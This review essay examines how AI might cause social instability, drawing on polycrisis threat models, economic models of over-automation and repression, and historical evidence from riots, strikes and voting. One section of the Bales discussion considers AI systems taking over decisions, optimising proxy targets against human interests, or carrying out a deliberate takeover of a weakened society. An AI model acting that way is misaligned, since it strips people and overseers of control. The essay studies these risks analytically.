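*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the most careful account of how all these harms might work together. A threat model systematically describes how something could lead to disaster. Bales compares the exercise to the work of NASA engineers, who look for plausible ways a mission could fail without having to prove that any will occur. He claims only that an AI polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, not that it is likely, and he deliberately leaves AI's benefits aside.

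He also begins from fairly undramatic assumptions. At the outset no single government or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. The argument then has three parts:

- **HARMS:** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- **INTERACTION:** these harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.
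- **CATASTROPHE:** the combined damage will be large enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

Few people would dispute HARMS. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Not all of these harms have to happen, as long as enough of them do. To illustrate their scale, he cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost the British health service £92 million. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he could still call language models' hacking skills rudimentary, but they no longer are.

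Bales's argument depends mostly on INTERACTION. He proposes that some harms reduce a society's capacity to respond to problems, which makes every other harm more damaging. He chooses this general mechanism over going through the harms in pairs (for instance, hackers might steal the design of a new weapon), and describes four ways it could operate.

One theory is that the social contract breaks down. Bales draws on Peter Turchin, who studies recurring patterns in history, and on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. When inequality rises, a place in the elite becomes more valuable, and more people compete for one, partly to avoid falling behind and partly to gain a share of power. Some who miss out decide they have no chance under the existing system and try to overthrow the people at the top. They find followers among the many others whom inequality has alienated. The conflict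 can take the form of chronic unrest or a coup attempt, and it leaves the government less able to do anything else. AI could increase the number of frustrated competitors if it eliminated the junior jobs in which lawyers and managers now start their careers. Turchin has also used this mechanism to make forecasts, which can be tested only against the historical record.

The capacity to respond can also run out, because regulators, hospitals, police and engineers who are dealing with one AI-related emergency cannot deal with another. During the worst weeks of Covid-19, British hospitals had little capacity left for anything else. After a long run of disasters, people who still have the means to respond may also become fatigued and stop believing that it is worth trying.

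Powerful people may feel less need than others to address social harm when they can pay to avoid it. A rich family can use a private hospital when a software failure closes the public one, and can move to a gated community when the streets become dangerous. Bales cites Jared Diamond's argument that this sort of insulation contributed to past collapses. However, money protects people much less from a failing power grid or a war than from a bad school.

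The fourth way is that information becomes less reliable. If disinformation spreads while AI is changing society quickly, people may hold false beliefs, distrust accurate sources, or retreat into groups that share no facts with one another. They would then find it hard to agree on what has gone wrong, and even harder to agree on what to do.

Harms can also weaken each other. Bales concedes in a footnote that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, though he expects such effects to be outweighed in the worst scenarios. That is reasonable when describing a bad outcome, but it means he has shown how INTERACTION could be true, not that harms usually interact in the way it describes.

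### When feedback runs away

Bales also describes feedback loops, in which harms strengthen their own causes. In one such loop, disinformation makes a society work less well, which raises unemployment. The unemployed become more alienated, and alienated people believe more disinformation. He notes that a loop like this is most worrying when the effect shrinks slowly, or not at all, from one round to the next.

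A little arithmetic makes clear how much depends on this. Suppose a first shock does harm h, and each later round adds a fraction r of the harm done in the round before. The total is

h + rh + r²h + r³h + … = h/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, feedback doubles the original harm. If r is 0.9, it multiplies the harm by ten, and at 0.95 by twenty. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop changes. A β above 1 in the formula of Bohdal and colleagues belongs to this runaway case.

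Feedback alone is therefore no reason to expect collapse. Most loops may settle at an unpleasant but bearable level of harm. But nobody has measured r for a loop that runs through disinformation, jobs and alienation, and when r is close to 1, a small error in estimating it would greatly change the predicted outcome.

By the same sum, a government that brings r down from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the total from ten times the original harm to two and a half times. It would often have time to do so, because with r at 0.9 the harm takes 22 rounds to reach nine-tenths of its final size. If each round works through hiring and elections and lasts a year, that leaves about two decades to act, but when trading programs react to one another every second, 22 rounds pass in 22 seconds, too fast for people to respond.

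### From severe damage to permanent loss

Bales calls his argument for CATASTROPHE speculative. He considers three ways interacting harms could end humanity's potential, none of which is a simple breakdown of order.

Power could become extremely concentrated if a few people, companies or countries gain the most from AI, use surveillance and automated armies to protect their position, and face institutions too weak or divided to break up their monopolies. This could happen even if AI also weakens governments. One state may weaken while another grows stronger, or coup leaders may overthrow a weakened government and then build a very strong state.

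People could also lose control to many interacting AI systems without any of them seizing it. The same competition could lead groups to delegate more and more, until AI makes most of the decisions that shape society. Some of these systems would serve narrow interests and work against one another at everyone's expense. Others would optimise for a measurable target such as GDP instead of the well-being people care about. This closely resembles gradual disempowerment, except that Bales expects the polycrisis to speed it up and leave people less able to reverse it.

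Social harm could also make a deliberate AI takeover easier. An AI system would need less skill and ambition to take over a society that had already given it authority over weapons and infrastructure, and whose people could not agree that anything was wrong. Concentrated power may also be easier to capture. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because a single strike in South America could take over a whole state. He presents these points as support for existing arguments about takeover, not as a new argument.

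A weakened society would also be more exposed to a pandemic or nuclear war. The risk-factor argument depends mainly on this claim, though Bales puts it in a footnote.

How large is the gap between severe disruption and an existential outcome? Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. They divide the total probability in two:

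P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C)

C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids an existential outcome after such a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of C is 5%. Rodriguez's estimates of the chance of recovery from a collapse ranged from 97% to 99.99%. The first term would be 0.15% if Q were 97%, and 0.0005% if Q were 99.99%. Two people who agree about unemployment, riots and blackouts could therefore still differ by a factor of 300 in their estimates of the existential risk.

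Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society's failure to recover by some date would not prove that it never could. Anyone who claims a collapse is permanent also needs to explain what rules out every realistic path to recovery. Backup systems, independent suppliers and local organisation can interrupt a cascade of failures, provided they do not depend on whatever has failed.

By that standard, the accounts of riots, civil wars and blackouts are incomplete, because they explain how a society might break down but not what would prevent it from recovering. Kulveit and colleagues, and Bales in his account of concentrated power, do better because they describe people losing the means to correct their institutions. Such a loss belongs mostly in the second term of the equation, which doesn't require a catastrophe to happen first. The theories are stronger as explanations of how a bad order could last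 than of why nobody could rebuild after a collapse.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for considering only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, people remain mostly passive as society moves towards disaster. Jedlička argues that history gives little reason to expect such passivity, because people have repeatedly organised to resist disruptive machines. The professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may also be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

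The scenarios also assume that much the same thing happens everywhere. Jedlička points out that the European Union, with its tradition of labour protection and social insurance, may absorb job losses better than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the deployment of AI and what people hear about it. A worldwide loss of human influence would require very different political systems to fail in compatible ways.

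Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and give a reason why it might stop working, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries along the way. But automated police and complete surveillance would take years to introduce, and neither theory covers that period in much detail, even though strikes, elections and riots could still change the outcome during it.

Opposition to AI could itself be destabilising. Jedlička stresses that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, whom the public blames for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused it. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence because of it. The split could deepen if some people come to love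 their AI companions and defend them, while others feel that AI is managing their lives and rebel.

The conflict could begin before the feared technology exists. "Technological singularity" commonly means the point at which AI development takes off and transforms the world. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society triggered by the mere expectation of that point. People who believe that advanced AI is about to arrive might force governments to restrict it, and their prediction would then not come true. If they failed, the technology would arrive in a society already in conflict over it.

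Resistance could therefore either help or harm stability. It could slow a harmful deployment and so reduce the damage from lost jobs or surveillance. But riots and political violence are themselves social instability, and they could set off loops of their own. In the sum above, a protest movement might lower r for one harm and raise it for another.

Jedlička acknowledges having no way to predict which effect would be stronger. The idea of a social singularity is also hard to test in advance, since revolutions tend to surprise even their participants. Society might follow the gradual scenarios for years and then erupt with little warning. A failed uprising could leave its supporters worse off, because suppressing it may strengthen the existing order for decades or fix a society's course permanently.

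## Economic models of automation that outruns adjustment

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to keep firms replacing people even when the result harms everyone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model a version of this claim in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for the firms as a group, even if every manager foresees the result.

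### The layoff trap

Several identical firms sell the same product. At first people do all the work, and then each firm decides what share of its tasks, *a*, to hand to AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing firms | 10 |
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of AI per task | 0.3 |
| s | Saving per automated task, w − c | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's product | 0.5 |
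| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.3 |
| ℓ | Demand lost per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | 0.35 |
| k | How steeply the cost of fitting AI into the work rises | 1 |

Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task costs more to hand over. Compared with no automation at all, a firm's profit per task changes by

sa − ℓā − ½ka²

where ā is the average share that all firms automate. A single firm makes up only 1/N of that average. If it automates one more task, it saves s, pays ka to fit the AI in, and loses only ℓ/N in sales. It stops when s − ℓ/N − ka = 0, which gives

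a = (s − ℓ/N)/k = 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5%

If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss ℓ and choose

a = (s − ℓ)/k = 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%

When all ten firms automate at 35%, each firm's profit rises by 6.1% of a wage per task. At 66.5% the gain is only 1.2%, and workers' income has fallen by nearly half instead of about a quarter. But a firm that goes back to 35% while its nine rivals stay at 66.5% ends up 3.8% of a wage below where it started, because it still loses the customers its rivals laid off. And if all ten stay at 35%, any one of them can raise its gain to 11.1% by automating more. A firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so foresight doesn't help.

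More competition widens the gap. A monopolist would choose 35% because it bears the whole loss, while two firms would choose 52.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst over-automation in industries with many small competitors, not among the technology giants.

### Why only the tax closes the gap

A Pigouvian tax, one set equal to the cost an action imposes on others, can charge a firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates a task. The right rate per task is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.315 in the example. This lowers the saving per task from 0.7 to 0.385, and each firm then chooses to automate 35% of its tasks. If the government spends the revenue on retraining and η rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the required rate falls to 0.18.

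Other policies fail in the model because they leave the gain from automating one more task unchanged, or change it too little. A universal basic income adds the same amount to every firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. It protects people's living standards, but firms still choose 66.5% automation. A profit tax also fails because the choice that gives the highest profit before a 30% tax still gives the highest profit after it.

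A voluntary agreement would have to include every firm. If five of the ten firms kept to a pact, they would automate 52.5% of their work and the other five would stay at 66.5%. Every member would also gain by cheating, and rivals can't easily see how much of a firm's work AI does. Giving workers shares in their own firms would help little. Even if workers received all the profits, automation would fall only to 63.6%, because most of what they spend goes to competitors.

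These conclusions apply to only one specific failure. A basic income might be an excellent way to keep people fed and a country calm, but the equations include neither effect. They also leave out two practical problems with the tax, which actual proposals for such taxes have had to deal with. Officials have to decide what counts as an automated task, and firms may move the work abroad.

### How far to trust the model

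The example assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's product. That is reasonable if the "industry" is a large part of the economy, but not if it is customer support. If workers spent 1% of their income there, ℓ would be 0.007, and firms would automate 69.9% when 69.3% would be best for them jointly. Nearly all the lost spending would hurt other industries, and an agreement within the industry would not take that harm into account. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single-industry model therefore understates the problem. They may be right, but a model of the whole economy also has to include forces that reduce the problem.

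One of these is owners' spending, which the basic model sets at zero. Objections to stories of collapsing demand often start from the point that money a firm saves on wages doesn't vanish. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* holds that basic economics rules out one such story, a scenario from Citrini Research that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite as an example of public worry. In an extension of their model, owners spend part of their profits in the industry, and the gap narrows but doesn't close. Firms in the example automate 63.6% if owners spend half their profits there, and 51.6% if they spend nine-tenths.

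Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation lowers long-run consumption when few people own the gains and displaced workers struggle to learn new skills, but raises consumption when ownership is broader and the technology is more productive.

How quickly displaced workers find new jobs also matters. If new jobs and benefits replaced 80% of lost wages, ℓ would be 0.1, and firms would automate 69% when 60% would be best. With full replacement the gap would disappear, and if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The model has only one period, so η is fixed, but in reality it should rise as people find work. The trap may therefore be a problem of the transition. A ten-year transition would still be a serious problem, and studies of earlier layoffs found large and persistent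 losses of earnings.

The model's measure of harm has a further weakness. Its firms always make the same amount and sell all of it, so a fall in demand lowers the price but not output. The "loss" is a loss of money income, and people with less money also face lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a case where AI produces more than a worker does. Better AI then widens the gap, because each firm tries to take customers from the others, but they concede that their measure understates what buyers gain from cheaper goods.

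Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model the same mechanism in a whole economy, where output can fall. Automation moves income from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to owners, who save more. If the central bank does nothing, spending and investment weaken, and unemployment rises even though each worker produces more. If it cuts interest rates far enough to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. This is difficult because the cuts at first cause inflation: real wages have to fall, and employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices rise instead. Later, interest rates may reach zero and be unable to fall further. Fornaro and Wolf therefore also recommend employment subsidies, which make workers cheaper to hire and support their incomes. They do not predict a slump, and they describe tools a government could use besides an automation tax.

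*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) is the closest published response to the layoff model. It is about local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI and must decide whether to keep a full team of specialists as well. Salaries are a fixed cost, while AI fees rise with sales and leave the region.

In a made-up example, a full team costs a firm $400,000 a year and lets it keep 80 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees. Half a team costs $200,000, but the firm keeps only 60 cents. If every firm has a full team, local wages support sales of $1.05 million per firm. Each firm then earns $440,000, and one that cut its team alone would earn $430,000. If every firm cuts its team, and workers spend half their wages locally, sales drop to $950,000 per firm. Each firm then earns $370,000, and one that rehired alone would earn $360,000. Both situations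 are stable because no firm gains by switching alone, but firms earn more when they all keep full teams.

In this version, firms would keep their teams if they expected other firms to do the same, so the policy can be temporary. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams, at no cost to the public, until the teams are restored. In the layoff model, the tax has to stay for as long as displaced workers' wages are not fully replaced. Which model fits depends largely on whether people working with AI still earn a higher profit margin than AI alone, and that advantage may not last.

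In the layoff model, workers lose income and buy less, but they never vote, strike or riot, and there is no government that could fall. The model gives a reason to think that firms may displace more people than benefits anyone, which is only the first step from deployment to instability. Even for that step, it is a warning about what could happen. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of the trap would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, on a scale that had not occurred when they wrote.

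### How fast to adopt a technology that may do lasting damage

Automating the same tasks later can be better than automating fewer of them. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation* (2025), study displaced workers who need time to find new work and cannot borrow to support themselves in the meantime. Suppose automating an office costs each clerk $10,000 this year and brings a gain of $11,000 per clerk next year. A firm that can borrow at 5% values that gain at about $10,500 today, so it automates. A clerk who could only borrow at 30% would value it at about $8,500, and would refuse even if the clerks received the whole gain. Firms ignore this difference, so they automate too fast. Unlike the layoff trap, this problem would arise even with a single firm, and the case for slowing down rests on the workers' welfare.

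Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a different reason for going slowly, which is that society may find out too late that a technology is harmful. In their model, a new technology lets output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy, or may cause mass unemployment. After a disaster, some industries can no longer switch back. It is best to adopt the technology in a given industry only once

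extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × cost of being stuck

Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the right-hand side shrinks and more industries should join.

For their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology are then stuck with it, and the yearly damage is one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. These shares follow from their formula:

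| Years without disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Industries that should have adopted, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The better technology should spread more slowly because misuse does more damage as the technology improves. A permanent harm that starts at D a year and grows at rate g has a present value of D/(ρ − g), where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, here 4%. The present value is 71 times D at 2.6% growth and 500 times D at 3.8%. A short delay gives up little of a benefit that will keep growing for centuries.

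That arithmetic is also a reason for caution about the 60-year figure, which depends on a growth rate just below the discount rate, where small changes in either have huge effects. If the damage in every industry were smaller than the output the technology adds, faster growth would be a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few industries use the technology. If people discover its faults mainly by using it, some early trials are worth the risk. The model gives better support for adopting the technology most slowly where mistakes would be hardest to undo than for any particular timetable.

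Private firms adopt the technology faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that is disastrous for democracy can be very profitable for a social media company. A separate tax for each industry would correct both problems. In the numerical example, an industry where the damage is four times output and firms bear half of it would face a tax starting at 71% of what the new technology produces there. In the fast-growth case the tax would start at five times that amount, which is effectively a ban. When officials can't set so many rates, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that they keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date and let the others choose freely.

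Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), considers the starkest irreversible damage, human extinction. AI raises growth to g a year but brings a yearly risk m of killing everyone, and society chooses how many years to use it before it stops for good. It should continue until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g/m

In Jones's main example g is 10% and m is 1%, so the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the left-hand side reaches 10 after 40 years, and society should stop then. By that time consumption has risen 55-fold, and there is a 33% chance that humanity has died out. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), society should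 stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction, about an eighth of the risk accepted in the first case.

Social instability could enter this calculation through m. If careless deployment raised the yearly risk from 1% to 1.2%, the 40 years would shrink to 23. Above 1.7% a year, it would be best never to start. Jones's model has no mechanism for such an increase, so these figures show only how sensitive the answer is to the yearly risk.

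### Revolt and repression

Very few economists have modelled what happens if people displaced by automation fight back. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr made the best attempt in *Automation and Repression* (2026), and knew of no earlier analysis that combined revolution with a model of automation.

In their model some people own capital and everyone else lives on wages. A worker who stays at home gets the wage w. One who joins a revolt pays a cost e and gets a reward b if it succeeds. It succeeds if enough others join, and nobody knows exactly how many that is. A worker is undecided when the expected reward just covers what revolt costs, so that

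chance of success × b = w + e

Acemoglu and colleagues derive from this that the regime survives with probability (w + e)/b. They assume that b is proportional to capital income per worker, because successful rebels seize that income. Higher wages therefore make the regime safer, and higher capital income per worker puts it in more danger.

Suppose that the reward is four times capital income per worker and e is zero. With half a unit of capital per worker, the market automates a third of all tasks, the wage is 1, and the regime has a 50% chance of surviving. If the capital stock doubles, the market automates half of all tasks and the wage stays at 1, but the regime's chance of surviving falls to 25%. Workers become more willing to rebel here only because there is more to take. If firms automate more tasks while the capital stock stays the same, wages fall, which can add to the danger because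 workers have less to lose by rebelling.

No single firm takes the risk of revolt into account when it automates. Acemoglu and colleagues suppose that a government acts for the owners as a group. If it can only limit automation, it chooses the level that maximises total wages, purely to protect the owners. But it might also tax incomes to fund public services that workers would lose by rebelling, or use force.

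Whether owners do better by redistributing or repressing depends on how far automation has gone. As machines take over more tasks, wages make up less of national income, and it takes more redistribution to keep people from rebelling, while the cost of an army and police stays at a fixed share of output. In one numerical example, repression costs 60% of output and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt. Once machines do nearly everything, owners who choose repression can expect 0.95 × 40%, or 38% of output. If they choose redistribution, the best tax rate is 50% and the regime survives with a probability of 60%, so they can expect 0.6 × 50%, or 30%.

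In the model, an economy that keeps accumulating capital ends up repressive unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression costs even more. It may provide generous public services at first and turn to repression later. Creating new jobs for people doesn't change this result. In a further extension, the country begins as a democracy, and the owners of capital become more willing to back a coup as capital grows.

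The result depends heavily on whom the government serves. Acemoglu and colleagues describe work by Roy and Saha (2025) in which workers with different skills vote on both automation and redistribution. The outcome is either full automation with redistribution or moderate automation without it. A democracy that survives could therefore share the gains, but the danger is that owners might not let it survive. The repression model also assumes that owners share a single interest and that no soldier changes sides. It gives a coherent account of how automation could lead to tyranny, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is, and nobody has tested it against data on AI.

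Tyranny in this model can end. If the 5% chance of a successful revolt applies to each year, the regime has a 60% chance of lasting a decade and less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, the regime would have a 99% chance of lasting a century. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could make a regime at least that durable.

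## Evidence from earlier machines: riots, strikes and votes

AI is too new for anyone to have seen whether a whole generation of workers adjusts to it. Earlier machines also displaced large groups of people, and court records, strike registers and election results show how some of them responded.

The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, are the most famous example, but they are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Britain was at war for most of those years and food was expensive. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) cites work by the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues suggesting that the riots had a "multitude of causes". A natural experiment makes it easier to isolate the role of machines in a later wave of riots.

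### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers in the early nineteenth century spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks with a flail. This work provided up to half their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it slowly until about 1810 and faster after that. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

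In August 1830 labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, named after "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on local authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

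Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers naming their customers, and added the machines mentioned in official farm surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 13.6% of those with no recorded thresher and 26.1% of those with at least one.

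That gap could understate or overstate the machines' effect. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already restless, which would hide part of the effect, or some other feature of a parish may have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by using soil as a natural experiment. Early threshers were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers mostly grew on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Soil type, which neither farmers nor rioters chose, therefore affected how many machines a parish's farmers bought. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many threshers as parishes with none. They also had about 0.2 fewer riots each, a large difference given the average of 0.3.

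The method would fail if growing wheat provoked riots for a reason other than the machines. But a parish's soil had no clear relationship with its poor relief, population density or number of riots before 1830, so wheat parishes were not generally more rebellious. This makes the machines the most likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out something peculiar to 1830, such as that year's poor harvest hurting wheat districts most.

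The size of the effect is less certain. In a simple comparison, each recorded thresher is associated with 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots. The estimate based on soil is 6.4 to 6.6, which seems implausibly high. Most of the difference probably comes from machines that nobody advertised. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those, about one in nine, had appeared in the advertisements. If only one in nine machines was recorded everywhere, 6.4 riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine.

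In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre, where labourers had somewhere else to go, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land, on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive because they rest on simple comparisons. The soil method is too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

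In a blog post for the LSE, they conclude that modern societies should think about safety nets and other employment rather than slowing the adoption of technology. The result on nearby towns supports the point about employment. But their study did not compare fast adoption with slow adoption, so it gives little reason to reject slower adoption. England also had a safety net in 1830, the Poor Laws, which was already under strain.

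Caprettini and Voth note that the riots helped bring about a period of institutional reform. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where riots had occurred. The published article omits this claim, so it deserves less weight, but it fits the idea that unrest can slow a technology's development and adoption.

### Decades of slow wage growth

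The labourers of 1830 had lived through a period when the economy grew but most workers gained little. The economic historian Robert Allen called this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) quotes Allen's figures, which show that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Output therefore grew by about 0.6% a year and wages by about 0.2%, so a worker's pay could rise very little over a whole career.

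In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen found that the rate of profit doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century and that profits grew as a share of national income. After about 1850, wages rose in line with productivity. People who fear that AI will enrich owners first and workers much later, if at all, usually cite this history as the precedent.

*Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) disputes part of this account. Crafts agrees that what workers could buy with their wages grew more slowly than output per worker, but he finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Both can be true if the things workers made became cheaper relative to the things they bought. Suppose a weaver produces 50% more cloth, the price of cloth falls by a third, and the weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same. The weaver can buy no more bread than before,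 but the mill owner also earns the same total from the cloth, so the share paid in wages is unchanged. Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical example of labour-saving technology seriously reducing labour's share must look elsewhere.

The disagreement matters for economic models in which automation moves income from workers to owners, since Crafts's figures remove their best-known precedent. It matters less for the history of unrest, because a family that could afford little more bread after decades of economic growth had reason to be angry whichever account is right. But the pause alone cannot show that machines caused the anger, because it was a national trend and we cannot observe how Britain would have fared without steam engines.

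### Swedish strikes for a share of the gains

New technology can also lead to conflict by making workers more valuable. Sweden's electricity grid reached less than 5% of the country's parishes in 1906 and more than 40% by 1916. Over the same period, Sweden became one of the most strike-prone countries in the industrialised world.

Molinder and colleagues examined whether electrification and strikes were connected. The Swedish state had built large hydroelectric plants at big waterfalls, at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, and planned a line to join them. Parishes between the plants got electricity early because of where they happened to lie. The researchers compared 192 parishes along this line with 2,278 others, before and after connection. In 1900 the two groups had similar-sized workforces and similar strike rates.

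| Outcome | Estimated change after connection |
|---|---|
| All strikes | +11% |
| Strikes for higher pay | +10% |
| Strikes against wage cuts or layoffs | +3% |
| Number of workers on strike | +42% |
| Size of the labour force | +11% |

Most of the extra strikes were attempts to win more from employers who needed staff. Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes in the whole register that may have been meant to block a new technology. The increase came from industry and services, where employment was growing. Farm workers did not strike more often, although electric motors could replace many of them, and agriculture's share of the population fell by about 2.3 percentage points.

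The farm workers' silence doesn't prove that they were content. People whose jobs are disappearing have little to threaten an employer with, and Swedish farm labourers had no lasting national union until 1918. A strike register therefore misses much of the distress among people who lose from a technology. It also leaves out violence, such as the 1908 bombing of a ship in Malmö that carried British strikebreakers.

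England and Sweden differed in many ways besides their machines, so comparing them is only a rough guide, but the contrast fits the result on manufacturing towns. Threshing machines took away winter work and created almost no new skilled jobs, while electricity brought new employers to the countryside. In the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, threshing machines correspond to a low η and electricity to a high one, where η is the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace.

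### Industrial robots and the radical right

Workers in modern Western Europe rarely riot over new machines, but they can vote against the parties in power. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015, when manufacturers were installing robots in large numbers.

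It is surprisingly hard to identify the voters whom robots had harmed. A man who lost a good job in a car factory and now cleans a fast-food restaurant would look safe from automation if a researcher considered only his current job. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated which job each person would probably have had in the early 1990s, before most of the robots arrived, given their age, sex, education and region. Their measure is

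exposure = growth in the country's robots × Σ (chance of working in occupation *j* × how automatable *j* is)

where Σ means adding up over all occupations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a man in a car-making region would have had a 60% chance of being a machine operator, with an automatability of 0.9, and a 40% chance of being a driver, with 0.7. His vulnerability is 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82. If his country's stock of robots grew by 10% in the two years before an election, his exposure is 0.082. A woman with a degree and a vulnerability of 0.3 would have an exposure of 0.03.

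Firms tend to buy robots during booms, when voters may be happier with mainstream parties, and this could hide some of the effect. In an earlier working paper, *We Were the Robots* (2019), Anelli and colleagues therefore used robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption at home. Robots get cheaper and more capable everywhere at once, whereas a local election in Lombardy is unlikely to affect what car makers install in Sweden. Economists call such a predictor an instrument, and the Swing study used soil in the same way.

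With this method, a difference in exposure of 0.051, about the gap between the two people in the example, raised the probability of voting for a radical-right party by 2.8 percentage points. Bocconi University, where all three researchers work, gives a similar figure for the 2021 study: 3.5 points between voters at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. Average support for such parties in the sample was only about 5%, so an effect that was small across the whole electorate was large relative to their support.

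The working paper also examines some of the steps between exposure to robots and voting. More exposed people were less likely to have a permanent job, more worried about becoming unemployed, less satisfied with their government and with how democracy worked in their country, and less confident that they could influence politics. Left-wing parties that promised redistribution made no clear gains from exposure to robots, and the mainstream left lost votes. Anelli and colleagues suggest several reasons, including weaker unions and the radical right's promise to take back control from impersonal global forces.

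One weakness is that the measure depends on age, sex and education. Older men who left school early might have moved to the right for reasons unconnected with robots, and the measure would capture some of that shift. When Anelli and colleagues controlled for people's present occupational class and basic values, the estimated effect fell by about a quarter. In the 2021 study, the result also held after they controlled for hostility to immigration, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation.

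A vote for a legal party is not social instability. The fall in satisfaction with democracy is more worrying because it suggests that some people were losing faith in the system as well as in its leaders.

Robots mainly threatened manual workers, whereas AI can also do the work of lawyers, accountants and programmers. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) uses a survey that asked about 1,000 people in each of 27 countries whether a robot, software, an algorithm or AI was likely to replace them in their job within five years. About a third of economically active respondents thought so, whether or not they had a degree. Graduates who felt vulnerable were about three percentage points more likely than other graduates to support a populist or radical-right party. There was no such difference among people without a degree, which is odd given the findings on robots.

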